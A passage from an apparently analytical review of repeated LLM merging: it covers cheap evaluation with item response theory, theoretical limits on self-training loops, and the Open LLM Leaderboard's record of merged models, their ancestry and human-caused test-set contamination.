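Tests with more questions reduce the role of luck but take longer. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) found in *MERGE³* that a single NVIDIA 4090, a consumer graphics card, could test eight merged models on 1,000 GSM8K questions each in 12 hours. At that rate, the 1,000 trials of Sakana AI's search would take about 62 days.

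Their method tests each merge on only 20 to 100 questions and estimates how it would do on the rest. The estimate comes from item response theory, which test designers use for exams such as the GRE. It describes a model by a list of abilities γ (15 numbers here) and a question by the abilities it requires, α, and its difficulty, β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α·γ − β))

Mencattini and colleagues fit α and β to public leaderboard results, and each parent's γ to its answers on the full test. They assume that merging two models combines their abilities linearly, so the merged model has γ = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂. They therefore need the merged model to answer only a few questions to estimate λ₁ and λ₂, and they use the formula to predict its remaining answers.

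They report these results for merges of maths models with a Japanese one:

| Search | Merges tested | Questions per merge | Time on one card | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 h 20 min | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10 h 30 min | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 h 15 min | 34% |

The first row differs from the others in the number of merges as well as the number of questions, so shorter tests may not explain the whole gap. In the four MERGE³ runs, which are a cleaner comparison, accuracy was eight points lower with 20 questions than with 100.

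Under the linear assumption, if λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, the merged model's predicted chance of answering each question correctly lies between its parents' chances. The merged model can still beat both parents overall. Suppose one parent has a 98% chance on algebra questions and 27% on geometry, and the other has the reverse. The formula gives an equal merge an 81% chance on both, while each parent averages 63%. But the formula can't predict a skill that both parents lack, so a search that relies on it would tend to underrate a merge that had one. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that merging can damage abilities in non-linear ways, but they defend the assumption by saying they only care about merges that improve. On six existing merged models, their estimates were more accurate than those of general-purpose methods.

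The final test isn't fully independent either. The selection questions came from the GSM8K test set and the final evaluation used the rest, but the method estimates the parents' abilities from the full set. Some information about the final questions therefore reached the search.

They also ran the same search on an Italian model merged with itself, to check whether their merges had only adapted to the prompt format. Its accuracy fell, whereas merging the Italian model with a maths model had raised accuracy. This is evidence against the prompt explanation, although the search has very little to adjust when a model is merged with itself.

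### When the models do the judging

A stricter version of the loop has no answer key, and the models judge their own work or one another's. Most of the relevant theory is about a single model trained on its own answers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write 128 answers to each question, rate them and discard the low-rated ones. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. A model can improve by training on the remaining answers only if its original answers vary in quality, its ratings are informative, and the training reproduces the quality of the selected answers.

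On school maths, the larger models had a positive gap with most ways of judging answers, while the smallest generally had none. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a trivia fact or doesn't, so checking its answers adds little. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but most models gained nothing.

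They then repeated the cycle of judging and retraining on school maths. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. They suspect that the models were rejecting rare correct answers.

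Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model can gain anything from its own judgments. Calculating the probability that a model assigns to a given answer is easy, but finding its most probable answer can require an enormous search. Training on the most probable answers found so far makes the model produce them more readily, which they call sharpening. It adds no information, but it makes some of what the model already contains easier to get out. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient

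C = average over questions x of 1 / π(y\*|x)

where π(y\*|x) is the probability of the model's favourite answer. If that answer comes up once in 1,000 attempts on every question, C is 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to C. Methods that explore more actively can sometimes avoid this.

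Sharpening helps only if the model's most likely answers are good. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with rewards from the model itself also converges towards sharpening. This training improves performance when the model's confidence matches correctness, but otherwise reinforces its errors.

### What a closed loop cannot learn

Other work from 2026 derives general limits from the data-processing inequality. If someone computes Z₁ from Z₀ and random numbers alone, then for any outside quantity X,

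I(X; Z₁) ≤ I(X; Z₀)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that train on their own output, on the assumption that they get no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed verifier. It also describes a judge model that had to infer its own marking criteria. The judge became less reliable during training even though the answers it was marking stayed the same.

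*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves a similar limit for debates between copies of one model that receive the evidence only at the start. If the copies receive the evidence again in every round, the expected amount of information no longer falls and can rise.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 rounds of R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions, another answers them, and the most common answer counts as correct. Accuracy on separate maths problems peaked in round 4 and later declined. The paper's measure of the new content in each round's data had already reached zero in round 3.

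The data-processing inequality applies to merging when the pool is closed and its own models are used to evaluate candidates, because each new pool depends only on the old one and on random choices. It limits what the pool as a whole can contain, so a merged model can still contain more information than either parent. It no longer applies once someone selects models with an answer key, because the key is fixed independently of the models and so provides an outside signal.

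The results on self-training apply less completely to merging. Merging involves no retraining, so the sample bound of Huang and colleagues doesn't apply, but a merging loop still needs candidates that differ and a judge that can identify the better ones. A varied pool of models may help with judging. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's capacity and shrank with the capacity of the model that wrote the answers. A strong seed model could therefore usefully judge weaker ones, but this advantage should fade as merging makes the models more alike.

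*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns against reading too much into the inequality, since extra computation can make existing information more accessible without adding to it. This matters most for mathematics, where the answer follows from the question and the axioms. A closed pool can't learn about recent events, but the inequality doesn't prevent it from getting better at proofs. The more likely limit on proofs is the judging, which stopped helping after two or three rounds in Song and colleagues' experiments.

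## The record of merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest trial of repeated merging took place in 2023 and 2024, though nobody designed it. Volunteers uploaded models to Hugging Face, looked up their scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, merged the highest-scoring ones and uploaded the results. Each round of selection used scores based on the same answer keys.

Staff at the company had found that they couldn't reproduce many published scores. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* describes their solution, which was to put every model through the same questions in the same order. They ranked models by their average score on six tests:

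- ARC, grade-school science questions
- HellaSwag, a test of common sense about what happens next
- MMLU, questions on 57 subjects, including law, computer science and US history
- TruthfulQA, resistance to popular falsehoods
- Winogrande, common-sense reasoning about ambiguous sentences
- GSM8K, school maths problems

The average weights the six tests equally, so 13 more correct answers on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K raise it by about 0.16 points. Many of the gains described below are smaller.

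### Volunteers and AutoMerger

Around the end of 2023, merged models held many of the top places on the leaderboard. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, the user ajibawa-2023 complained that volunteers worked to fine-tune a model, only for someone else to merge it with others and take the top place. Another user in the discussion described people releasing versions one, two and three within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. Hugging Face staff declined to create a separate leaderboard because some merges were good, but they introduced a "merge" tag that uploaders could add to their models.

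Maxime Labonne then automated the practice with AutoMerger. According to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, it picked two models at random from the top 20 of the leaderboard and merged them, using SLERP with probability 0.4 and a combination of DARE and TIES with probability 0.6, with fixed settings for each method. Twenty models make only 190 pairs, so AutoMerger explored a small range of variations on models that already ranked highly.

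AutoMerger also produced YamshadowExperiment28-7B, the highest-ranked model of its size on the leaderboard on 8 April 2024. Labonne (2024), in *YamshadowExperiment28-7B*, describes it as a SLERP merge of Experiment28-7B and YamShadow-7B, which AutoMerger had also made. In the attention parts of the network, which relate words to one another, the blend shifts from pure YamShadow in the first layers to pure Experiment28 in the last. In each layer's other large blocks, it shifts in the opposite direction.

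In a post titled *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, Labonne warned that the result was probably a sign of overfitting. He reported that the model ranked only ninth among AutoMerger's models on a different set of tests, although the scores were close. It didn't seem smarter to him than earlier merges, and it failed several maths and reasoning problems he tried. It did beat all his previous models on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

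### Two ancestries of one model

Hu and colleagues reconstructed the family tree of YamshadowExperiment28-7B from uploaders' descriptions and followed its two longest branches. On Path 1, which has 14 merges, the score rises from 73.63 after the first merge to 76.86 after the last. On Path 2, which has 12 merges, it rises from 72.25 to the same 76.86.

The table follows Path 1. Hu and colleagues give the score, merge gain and kinship for each merge. They don't list the scores of the models that joined the path from outside, but for a merge of two parents these follow from the other figures:

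partner's score = 2 × (merged score − merge gain) − score of the parent already on the path

For the ninth merge this gives 2 × (76.58 − 0.065) − 76.29 ≈ 76.7.

| Merge | Partner's score (calculated) | Merged model's score | Merge gain | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 73.63 | +0.55 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 73.8 | 74.74 | +1.01 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 74.7 | 75.15 | +0.45 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 73.32 | −0.69 | 0.90 |
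| 5 | 75.0 | 74.77 | +0.59 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 74.7 | 74.80 | +0.05 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 75.0 | 75.52 | +0.60 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 76.3 | 76.29 | +0.38 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 76.7 | 76.58 | +0.07 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 76.8 | 76.67 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 76.5 | 76.68 | +0.11 | 0.99 |
| 12 | – | 76.64 | −0.02 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 76.6 | 76.60 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 76.6 | 76.86 | +0.25 | 0.98 |

Most of the rise came early. On Path 1, the score was 76.29 after the eighth merge, and the remaining six merges added 0.57. On Path 2, the score was 76.50 after the ninth merge, and the last three added 0.36. Hu and colleagues write that the late merges "averaged" 0.57 and 0.36, but their tables show that both figures are totals. They also count five late merges on Path 1 instead of six. The rise per merge was about 0.10 points on Path 1 and 0.12 on Path 2. The average merge gain was smaller, at 0.06 and 0.07, compared with 0.37 for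 the first eight merges of Path 1.

Kinship rose as the gains shrank. On Path 1 it averaged 0.83 over the first eight merges and 0.97 over the last six. The largest gain on either path, 2.89 points, came from the first merge of Path 2, which joined two fine-tuned models with a kinship of 0.02.

The two paths overlap, however, so they aren't independent experiments. They share their last three merges, and both include the models NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus as parents. Counting the shared merges once leaves 23 distinct merges.

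### Rising scores without better merges

Between the seventh and tenth merges on Path 1, the score rose from 75.52 to 76.67 as the path's models caught up with stronger ones from elsewhere in the community. The partners in those three merges had calculated scores of about 76.3, 76.7 and 76.8, and none of the merged models beat its partner. From the eighth merge to the thirteenth, no merged model beat its better parent by more than 0.01 points.

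Path 2 has a similar jump. Its ninth merge raised the score by 1.46 points, from 75.04 to 76.50, but the merge gain was only 0.29. The parents' average was 76.21, well above the 75.04 of the parent already on the path.

People had fine-tuned some of the models in these ancestries between merges, which may have contributed to the strong partners' scores. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data.

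The last merge beat both its parents by about a quarter of a point, equivalent to roughly 20 extra correct answers on GSM8K with no change on the other five tests. But AutoMerger made more than a hundred models. If luck alone gave their average scores a standard deviation of 0.1 points, we would expect the best of 100 to score about 0.25 points above the group's mean.

The published figures also contain errors of about this size. Experiment28-7B was a parent in the eleventh and fourteenth merges of Path 1, but its calculated score is 76.47 from the eleventh and 76.62 from the fourteenth. For the eighth merge of Path 2, one table gives a merge gain of +0.11 and another gives −0.07. I would not draw conclusions from the order of the last six scores, but the slowdown is much larger than these discrepancies.

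### Kinship and merge gain

Hu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.50 between kinship and merge gain (p = 0.063). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time. The correlation between kinship and the size of the gain, ignoring its sign, is −0.59 (p = 0.023). Two other measures of similarity give much the same results. Kinship therefore predicts how much a merge will change the score better than it predicts whether the score will improve, as one would expect if merging near-identical models produces another near-identical model.

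The published correlations seem to describe only the 14 merges of Path 1, a single line of descent that Hu and colleagues chose because it led to a winner. Their paper lists 37 merges of two parents, chosen to cover average scores from 70 to 76.86. One merge appears twice under slightly different spellings, and 13 of the 36 distinct merges scored below the mean of their parents. With 37 merges, a correlation of −0.50 would have a p-value of about 0.002, but the reported p-values fit a sample of about 14, and the merges of Path 1 give correlations of −0.51 and −0.60. The merges in Path 1 also aren't independent, since each merged model is usually a parent in the next merge.

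On Path 2 the same correlation is −0.97, but almost all of that comes from the first merge, which had unrelated parents and a large gain. Without that merge, the correlation is −0.54 across 11 merges. The correlation is also negative on Path 1, but some agreement is expected because the two paths share merges.

Hu and colleagues also compared kinship within three groups of five models: fine-tuned models, merges scoring around 73, and models from the top of the leaderboard. Kinship was higher in the higher-scoring groups and close to 1 in the top group. But the top group includes both YamshadowExperiment28-7B and its parent YamShadow-7B, so some of the similarity is there because one model was made from the other.

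They suggest stopping when kinship among the top models exceeds 0.9, which they estimate would save about 30% of the time with little loss. A rough version of their rule, which applies that threshold to the parents of each merge, would have ended Path 1 after its third merge and Path 2 after its eighth. Both paths later rose by more than 1.7 points because better partners arrived from outside. High kinship may be a reasonable signal to stop in a closed pool, but in an open one it can also be a reason to look for new parents.

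### Cause, symptom or ceiling

There is a good theoretical reason to think that similarity causes saturation: under the smoothness bound, the maximum reduction in loss from averaging is proportional to the squared distance between the parents. The parents in the first merge of Path 2 were 20.41 units apart in weight space, while those in the eleventh merge of Path 1 were only 0.62 apart. If the loss surface curves equally sharply in both places, the maximum reduction was about 1,100 times smaller for the later merge.

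Similarity between parents could also be a by-product of selection. Volunteers chose parents by score, and the top of the ranking filled up with descendants of the same few models, so parents would have become more closely related over time. Gains would have shrunk over the same period as the best available combinations were used up. Greater similarity would therefore correlate with smaller gains even if it did not cause them.

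Splitting Path 1 after the eighth merge gives some support to this second reading. The correlation between kinship and merge gain is −0.40 among the first eight merges and +0.55 among the last six, where merges of more closely related parents tended to gain slightly more. Both samples are tiny, and kinship barely varies among the last six, but much of the overall correlation evidently reflects the difference between early and late merges.

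Separating the two explanations would require comparing merges whose parents have equal scores but differ in how closely they are related. The leaderboard offers no such comparison. Hu and colleagues' controlled experiments, which deliberately include a distantly related parent, come closer.

A ceiling on test scores would also produce this pattern. Once models answer nearly every question they can, gains shrink however different the parents are, while people keep choosing related models from the top of the list. The six tests did have room for higher scores. The results archived by Hugging Face include an average of 81.3, and the best scores on the individual tests range from 82.3 to 92.8. But those figures cover models of every size, and a model with seven billion weights may have a lower ceiling.

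The archive includes a series of 13 models called Matter, which use the Mistral design and have seven billion weights each. Their scores range from 41.8 to 60.3 on TruthfulQA and from 38.1 to 56.9 on GSM8K, but only from 60.6 to 62.9 on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. If other models of this size behave similarly, volunteers could raise their average score through gains on only some of the six tests, and the average would stop rising well before 81.3.

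### The wider population

Studies of many models avoid the problem of following one winner, but they provide less evidence about ability. The analysis of AutoMerger covers 110 of its models, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE and TIES. Their scores on three of four benchmark groups correlated negatively with their TruthfulQA scores, or at least did not rise with them. Scores on BigBench and two other groups had roughly symmetric, hump-shaped distributions.

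Models that did better on TruthfulQA tended to do worse on other benchmarks, which looks more like a trade-off between skills than general improvement. Five models served as the base in 47 of the 110 merges, and the most common of them, StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, came from the eleventh merge on Path 1.

The exact share of merges on the leaderboard is unknown because uploaders chose whether to tag their models as merged, so Crisostomi's figure of roughly 30% is approximate. fblgit pointed out in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that some uploaders described their models, including some in the top 50, as merged but submitted them as unmerged.

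The same gap affects family trees. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimates that over 60% of the links between models on Hugging Face are undocumented. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) present a tool that can recover some of them from the weights. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and compares this sample with known models. For a SLERP merge with a published recipe, the tool's estimate of the layer-by-layer blend had a 0.999 correlation with the true one. They have applied it to 55 models so far. Checking the ancestry of YamshadowExperiment28-7B this way would be useful, since Hu and colleagues had to rely on uploaders' descriptions.

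*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study, examined the records of 1.86 million models. It found that merges were considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model, so the leaderboard's top ranks exaggerated how common merging was. Some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations deep, but long ones were unusual. Among 191,072 documented fine-tuning links, about 21% led to a model with a known grandparent and 6% to one with a known great-grandparent.

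The number of models in each of the ten largest families followed an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Because the curves count models, the levelling off does not show that their capabilities saturated. Laufer and colleagues' measure of "genetic" similarity compares the text of models' descriptions and tags, which is different from measuring kinship. They found that descendants tend to list fewer languages than their base models. That fits specialisation better than steadily broadening ability, though uploaders who write less documentation may also leave languages out.

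*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) covers a newer family of 143 models descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B through merging and fine-tuning. The links are again very unevenly distributed, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct having the most. Volunteers had evidently moved to a new pool of models, which also depended heavily on a few popular parents.

### How the leaderboard ended

Hugging Face archived the leaderboard's first version in June 2024, after evaluating more than 7,500 models. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC; some showed signs of training on test questions or close copies of them; and some of the tests contained mistakes. GSM8K, for instance, treated a colon as the end of an answer, which unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models. Hugging Face also noted that several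 top-ranked models had gone through more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging, and that the community rarely used many of the models on the leaderboard.

The second version replaced all six tests with harder ones, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and murder mysteries about a thousand words long. It also rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned zero. Some models with high scores on GSM8K scored close to zero on the new mathematics test. Hugging Face suspected that fine-tuning for chat had harmed some models' mathematical ability by making them too wordy.

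This version lasted less than a year. In March 2025, burtenshaw declared the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" in a Hugging Face post and directed readers to the many specialised rankings the community had since built.

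## Test contamination and new training in the leaderboard record

The family tree of YamshadowExperiment28-7B records which models people merged, but not what they did to those models between merges. Part of that information is in the model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write for their models. Several of the parents had gone through more gradient training, and at least one person had trained a parent on modified test questions.

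### New training along both paths

Most of this training was direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training makes the model more likely to give the better one. DPO can take very little compute. The model card *UDKai_Garrulus* describes a run of a few minutes on one GPU.

Even the first entry on Path 1 isn't a pure merge. Hu and colleagues list distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp as a merge of two models, but *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B slerp*, a summary on the hosting site Featherless, describes it as a DPO fine-tune of that merge. Its merge gain of +0.55 therefore includes the effect of some training. The makers used Intel's "Orca pairs", a general preference dataset, and filtered out GSM8K training questions.

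The second merge produced Beagle14-7B. Labonne (2024, *NeuralBeagle14-7B*) then trained it with DPO on the same Orca pairs, and the result became a parent on both paths. This training left the leaderboard average unchanged at 74.74. He thought the run might have been unlucky, or that he was overusing a dataset already used to train several of the model's ancestors.

UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1, the other parent of Beagle14-7B, started from Intel's neural-chat model. fblgit says in *UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1* that he trained it on the Bagel data collection, using DPO and his own technique, UNA. Turdus also received new training, on modified Winogrande questions.

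The Experiment models, which supplied Path 1's strongest late partners, are the hardest to trace. *Experiment28-7B* mentions a new training and evaluation pipeline but names no data or parent model, and yam-peleg introduces *Experiment26-7B* in the same words. Two models fine-tuned separately from the Mistral base had a kinship of 0.02, whereas Experiment28 had a kinship of 0.99 with the merge it joined. Its maker therefore almost certainly started from the community's merges or a close relative of them.

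| Where it entered | Model | Training before it entered | Exposure to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1, merge 1; Path 2, merge 2 | Marcoroni-7B-v3 | DPO on Orca pairs, UltraFeedback and Nectar | Suspected |
| Path 1, after merge 1 | distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | DPO on filtered Orca pairs | Possible through Marcoroni |
| Path 1, merge 2 | UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 | DPO and UNA on Bagel | Alleged and denied |
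| Path 1, merges 3 and 6; Path 2, merge 5 | NeuralBeagle14-7B | DPO on Orca pairs | Possible through ancestors |
| Path 1, merge 3; Path 2, merge 6 | Turdus | DPO on modified Winogrande questions | Acknowledged by its maker |
| Path 1, merges 9–11 and 14; Path 2, merge 12 | Experiment series | Apparently some, on undisclosed data | Unknown |
| Path 2, merge 1 | neural-chat-7b-v3-3 and openchat-3.5-1210 | Fine-tuned seed models | Alleged for neural-chat |
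| Path 2, merge 5 | NeuralDaredevil-7B | Probably DPO, judging by Labonne's naming habits | Unknown |

So neither path used a closed pool. The table may also be incomplete, because Hu and colleagues give no training history for other partners such as MBX-7B-v3 and yam-jom-7B.

### The Marcoroni case

Marcoroni-7B-v3 matters most because it is an ancestor on both paths. Its makers trained an existing merge with DPO and reached the top of the leaderboard, and others used the result widely in their own merges. rishiraj, who had also uploaded CatPPT-base, the first merge on Path 2, brought the case to wider attention in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*.

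Marcoroni's makers said in *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3* that they had used parts of three public datasets, the Orca pairs, UltraFeedback and Nectar. *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* reports that the last two contain TruthfulQA prompts. natolambert had already raised the problem with UltraFeedback in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, but staff closed that discussion for inactivity. Marcoroni's makers said they had removed possible duplicates but did not say whether these included the TruthfulQA prompts.

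Users also found it suspicious that Marcoroni scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model its makers had started from. One of these critics later suggested that the gain might have an innocent explanation, because further fine-tuning could make a merge rely less on its base model and so repeat fewer of the falsehoods the base had picked up.

Staff wanted more proof before flagging Marcoroni. The model then disappeared from Hugging Face, and staff marked its results as "deleted" and closed the case. The makers' list of datasets is good evidence that Marcoroni was exposed to TruthfulQA prompts, but nobody established how many prompts remained or how much they raised the score. The evidence for the suspicion that it had also seen GSM8K test questions is weaker.

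### Turdus and the modified Winogrande questions

The evidence about Turdus comes from its maker. *udkai_Turdus* (Hromada, 2024) calls it "a less contaminated version" of Garrulus, a model that Hromada had contaminated on purpose. In fblgit's discussion *so whats the hypothesis?*, Hromada said he had slightly modified 1,200 Winograd problems and used them for DPO. The leaderboard tested models on Winogrande's validation set, which has 1,267 questions according to TensorFlow. The similar size suggests, but doesn't prove, that he used the test questions themselves. His training dataset later went offline.

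Hromada asked people to think twice before flagging Turdus because its average on five tests had risen by 0.2 points. ARC rose by 1.96, TruthfulQA by 1.47 and HellaSwag by 0.97, while MMLU fell by 0.32 and GSM8K by 3.04. His comparison left out the sixth test, Winogrande, on which Turdus scored 86.66 according to the full results udkai posted.

The rise on ARC could be a real improvement in language skills. In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, staff said that better scores after training on unrelated data count as transfer learning, not contamination. The model's maker also considered that the training might have exploited how the evaluation software scores answers. One participant proposed training on new questions of the same kind to see whether ARC still improved. This would have been a useful control, but no one in the discussion reported running it.

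The case against UNA-TheBeagle is weaker. A critic in the Garrulus discussion said fblgit had built it on a version of neural-chat trained on GSM8K data. fblgit replied that he had used an older version, although he called it "the latest" on his model card. Intel's *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, the card for an earlier version, mentions general instruction data and the Orca pairs, which would fit his reply. The critic also didn't say whether the data included GSM8K's test questions or only its training questions.

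### How merging passes on a leak

A merged model can inherit what its parents learned from test questions, even if the merge itself uses none. Averaging the parents' weights 50:50 halves a change that only one parent has but fully preserves a change that both inherited, so merging related models doesn't dilute contamination they share.

Marcoroni's descendants were repeatedly merged with one another in this way. On Path 1, Marcoroni was a parent in the first merge and an ancestor of models added in the third and fourth. Turdus descended from it through NeuralMarcoro14-7B, which *NeuralMarcoro14-7B* describes as a fine-tune of the Marcoroni merge that started the path. FernandoGPT-v1, added in the fourth merge, combined two more Marcoroni descendants.

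An advantage that both parents share also raises their offspring's score, so it mostly cancels out of the merge gain. But leaks on different tests can create a false gain. Suppose leaked questions add six points to one parent's TruthfulQA score and six to the other's GSM8K score. Each parent's six-test average is then one point too high. A merge that keeps both advantages has an average two points too high, so it shows a merge gain of +1 with no new ability.

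Turdus shows how large this effect could be. It averaged 72.25 on the five tests other than Winogrande, while NeuralBeagle14-7B averaged 73.21. With Winogrande included, where Turdus scored 86.66 and NeuralBeagle14-7B scored 82.40, the two models look almost equal, at 74.66 and 74.74. If their merge had kept Turdus's full Winogrande score and matched the parents' mean on every other test, its merge gain would have been (86.66 − 82.40) / 12 ≈ 0.36, compared with the actual gain of 0.45.

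The merge before that, with a gain of +1.01, raises a similar doubt about TruthfulQA. Labonne published scores for these models on a separate suite of four benchmark groups, one of which is TruthfulQA. Averaging the other three separately gives:

| Model | How it was made | TruthfulQA | Mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| openchat-3.5-0106 | Fine-tuning | 52.53 | 54.10 |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | DPO on a merge | 65.68 | 56.68 |
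| Beagle14-7B | Merge of the row above with UNA-TheBeagle | 69.44 | 56.05 |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | DPO on Beagle14-7B | 70.32 | 56.90 |

Beagle14-7B beat its listed parent by 3.76 points on TruthfulQA but scored 0.63 lower on the other benchmarks. Subsequent DPO training raised its score on those other benchmarks by 0.85. Differences below a point may be noise, and the other parent's scores are missing, but merging looks less impressive in these results than on the leaderboard. An equal TruthfulQA gain on the leaderboard would account for 0.63 of the 1.11 points by which Beagle14-7B beat the listed parent there.

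In *Discussion thread: Model contamination techniques*, the user Phil337 argued that contamination adds up when people merge models, so two parents with TruthfulQA scores inflated by 1.5 points each produce a model with a score inflated by nearly 3. That could happen if the parents had learned the answers to different questions, but the inflation would grow little if they had learned the same ones. His estimate that repeated merging and fine-tuning inflate scores by five to eight points rests on his private tests.

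Merging also hides where an advantage came from. Someone could merge two models in good faith without seeing their training data, and the models' cards might name only their immediate parents. In *Report*, SimSim93 told one uploader that a merge contained Garrulus. The uploader agreed that the model should carry a flag but didn't know how to add one.

### Flags, tags and hidden merges

Staff relied on users to report suspicious models. Habib's *flag model* shows that they kept a list of flagged models in the leaderboard's code, with a link to the discussion behind each entry. MichaelKarpe's *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* reported Turdus and a group of merges made from it, and staff then said they had flagged the models he cited. His report covered the account that uploaded the Turdus merges on both paths, and said that every seven-billion-weight model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B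 appeared to be contaminated.

Automatic detection was less conclusive. Staff tested several popular models for TruthfulQA contamination and flagged them, but users struggled to reproduce the results. For a merge called trinity-v1, one user trying to match the reported contamination score of 0.96 never got above 0.75, and another got 0.35. The scores depended on the reference model. With Llama-7B as the reference, even the Mistral base model got a contamination score of 0.91 for GSM8K. Staff later put this work on hold to concentrate on other software.

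The Open LLM Leaderboard's staff also hid merges from the default view. gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, objected that this put honest merges in the same category as flagged and deleted models. A staff member replied that nobody could reconstruct the history of "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and that the merges' scores often didn't translate well to actual use.

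Some uploaders responded by removing the "merge" tag. In *Announcement*, clefourrier introduced a program that flagged untagged merges until their owners restored the tag. Users disagreed over whether the tag should cover models that keep several parents' weights side by side, or models that repeat their own layers. clefourrier thought a fine-tuned merge still counted as a merge, and another user pointed out that uploaders could otherwise easily avoid the rule with a little fine-tuning. A participant then posted dozens more suspected cases, including SamirGPT-v1 from Path 2 and FernandoGPT-v1.

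### Useful models with inflated scores

Many users defended the flagged models because they liked using them. One said that go-bruins-v2.1.1, a flagged merge, handled humour and emotional dialogue better than anything else of its size. Another preferred it to much larger models for fantasy role-play. Phil337 agreed that merges often had fewer blind spots than their parents, but found them worse at logic and code, and thought this model deserved a score of about 66 instead of 75. These are personal impressions, but they concern tasks that the leaderboard didn't measure, so the leak of test questions doesn't show that they are wrong.

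fblgit argued that some leaked maths questions couldn't add two points on ARC, so the improvement must be real. Turdus weakens that argument, since it gained almost exactly two points on ARC after training on modified Winogrande questions. Labonne took a middle position. He said that staff should flag all the contaminated merges, including his own, and began rebuilding from cleaner parents, but he thought the current merges still seemed better than uncontaminated models.

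His published scores give that view some support. NeuralBeagle14-7B beats openchat-3.5-0106, which rishiraj considered free of contamination, by 17.8 points on TruthfulQA and by 2.8 points on the other three benchmark groups. The comparison can't separate the effect of merging from that of the extra DPO.

A user in xxyyy123's *Brainstorming* discussion found the same imbalance across the leaderboard. The best Mistral fine-tune on each test beat the base model by 35.3 points on GSM8K and 30.6 on TruthfulQA, but by only 1.1 on MMLU. But practice on similar maths problems can teach real skills, so the GSM8K gain isn't all due to leakage.

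### How much of the rise merging can explain

After the first merge, the score on Path 1 rose by 3.23 points. Merge gains account for 2.75 of those points, and the other 0.48 came from partners that outscored the model already on the path. More than half of the merge gains (1.46 points) came from the second and third merges, where leaked TruthfulQA and Winogrande questions could plausibly explain the improvement instead. The later merges, many of which used partners with undisclosed training data, added a net 1.29 points.

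The best evidence for merging is the first merge of Path 2, which gained 2.89 points from two unrelated fine-tuned models. Users had accused one parent, neural-chat, of GSM8K contamination, but contamination alone could hardly explain the gain. If the merge inherited neural-chat's GSM8K score and matched the parents' mean on the other tests, neural-chat would have needed to beat the other parent by about 35 points on GSM8K. The other parent scored 65.96 in Hu and colleagues' own evaluation, so neural-chat would have needed to score above 100%.

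But that was a single merge of two seed models, and the record has no evidence as convincing for later rounds. To determine how much merging, training and leaked questions each contributed to the later gains, researchers would have to score each parent and its offspring on new questions, and at least one parent, Marcoroni, is no longer on Hugging Face.

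## Experiments that merge repeatedly from a fixed set of models

A closed pool avoids the main problem with the leaderboard record, because nobody can add a newly trained model between merges. Hu and colleagues started with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and made every later model by merging. The three were MetaMath, a maths specialist; Instruct, Mistral AI's general assistant; and Open-chat, a chat model. Their respective average scores across TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K were 63.72, 61.82 and 66.28.

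### The greedy loop, generation by generation

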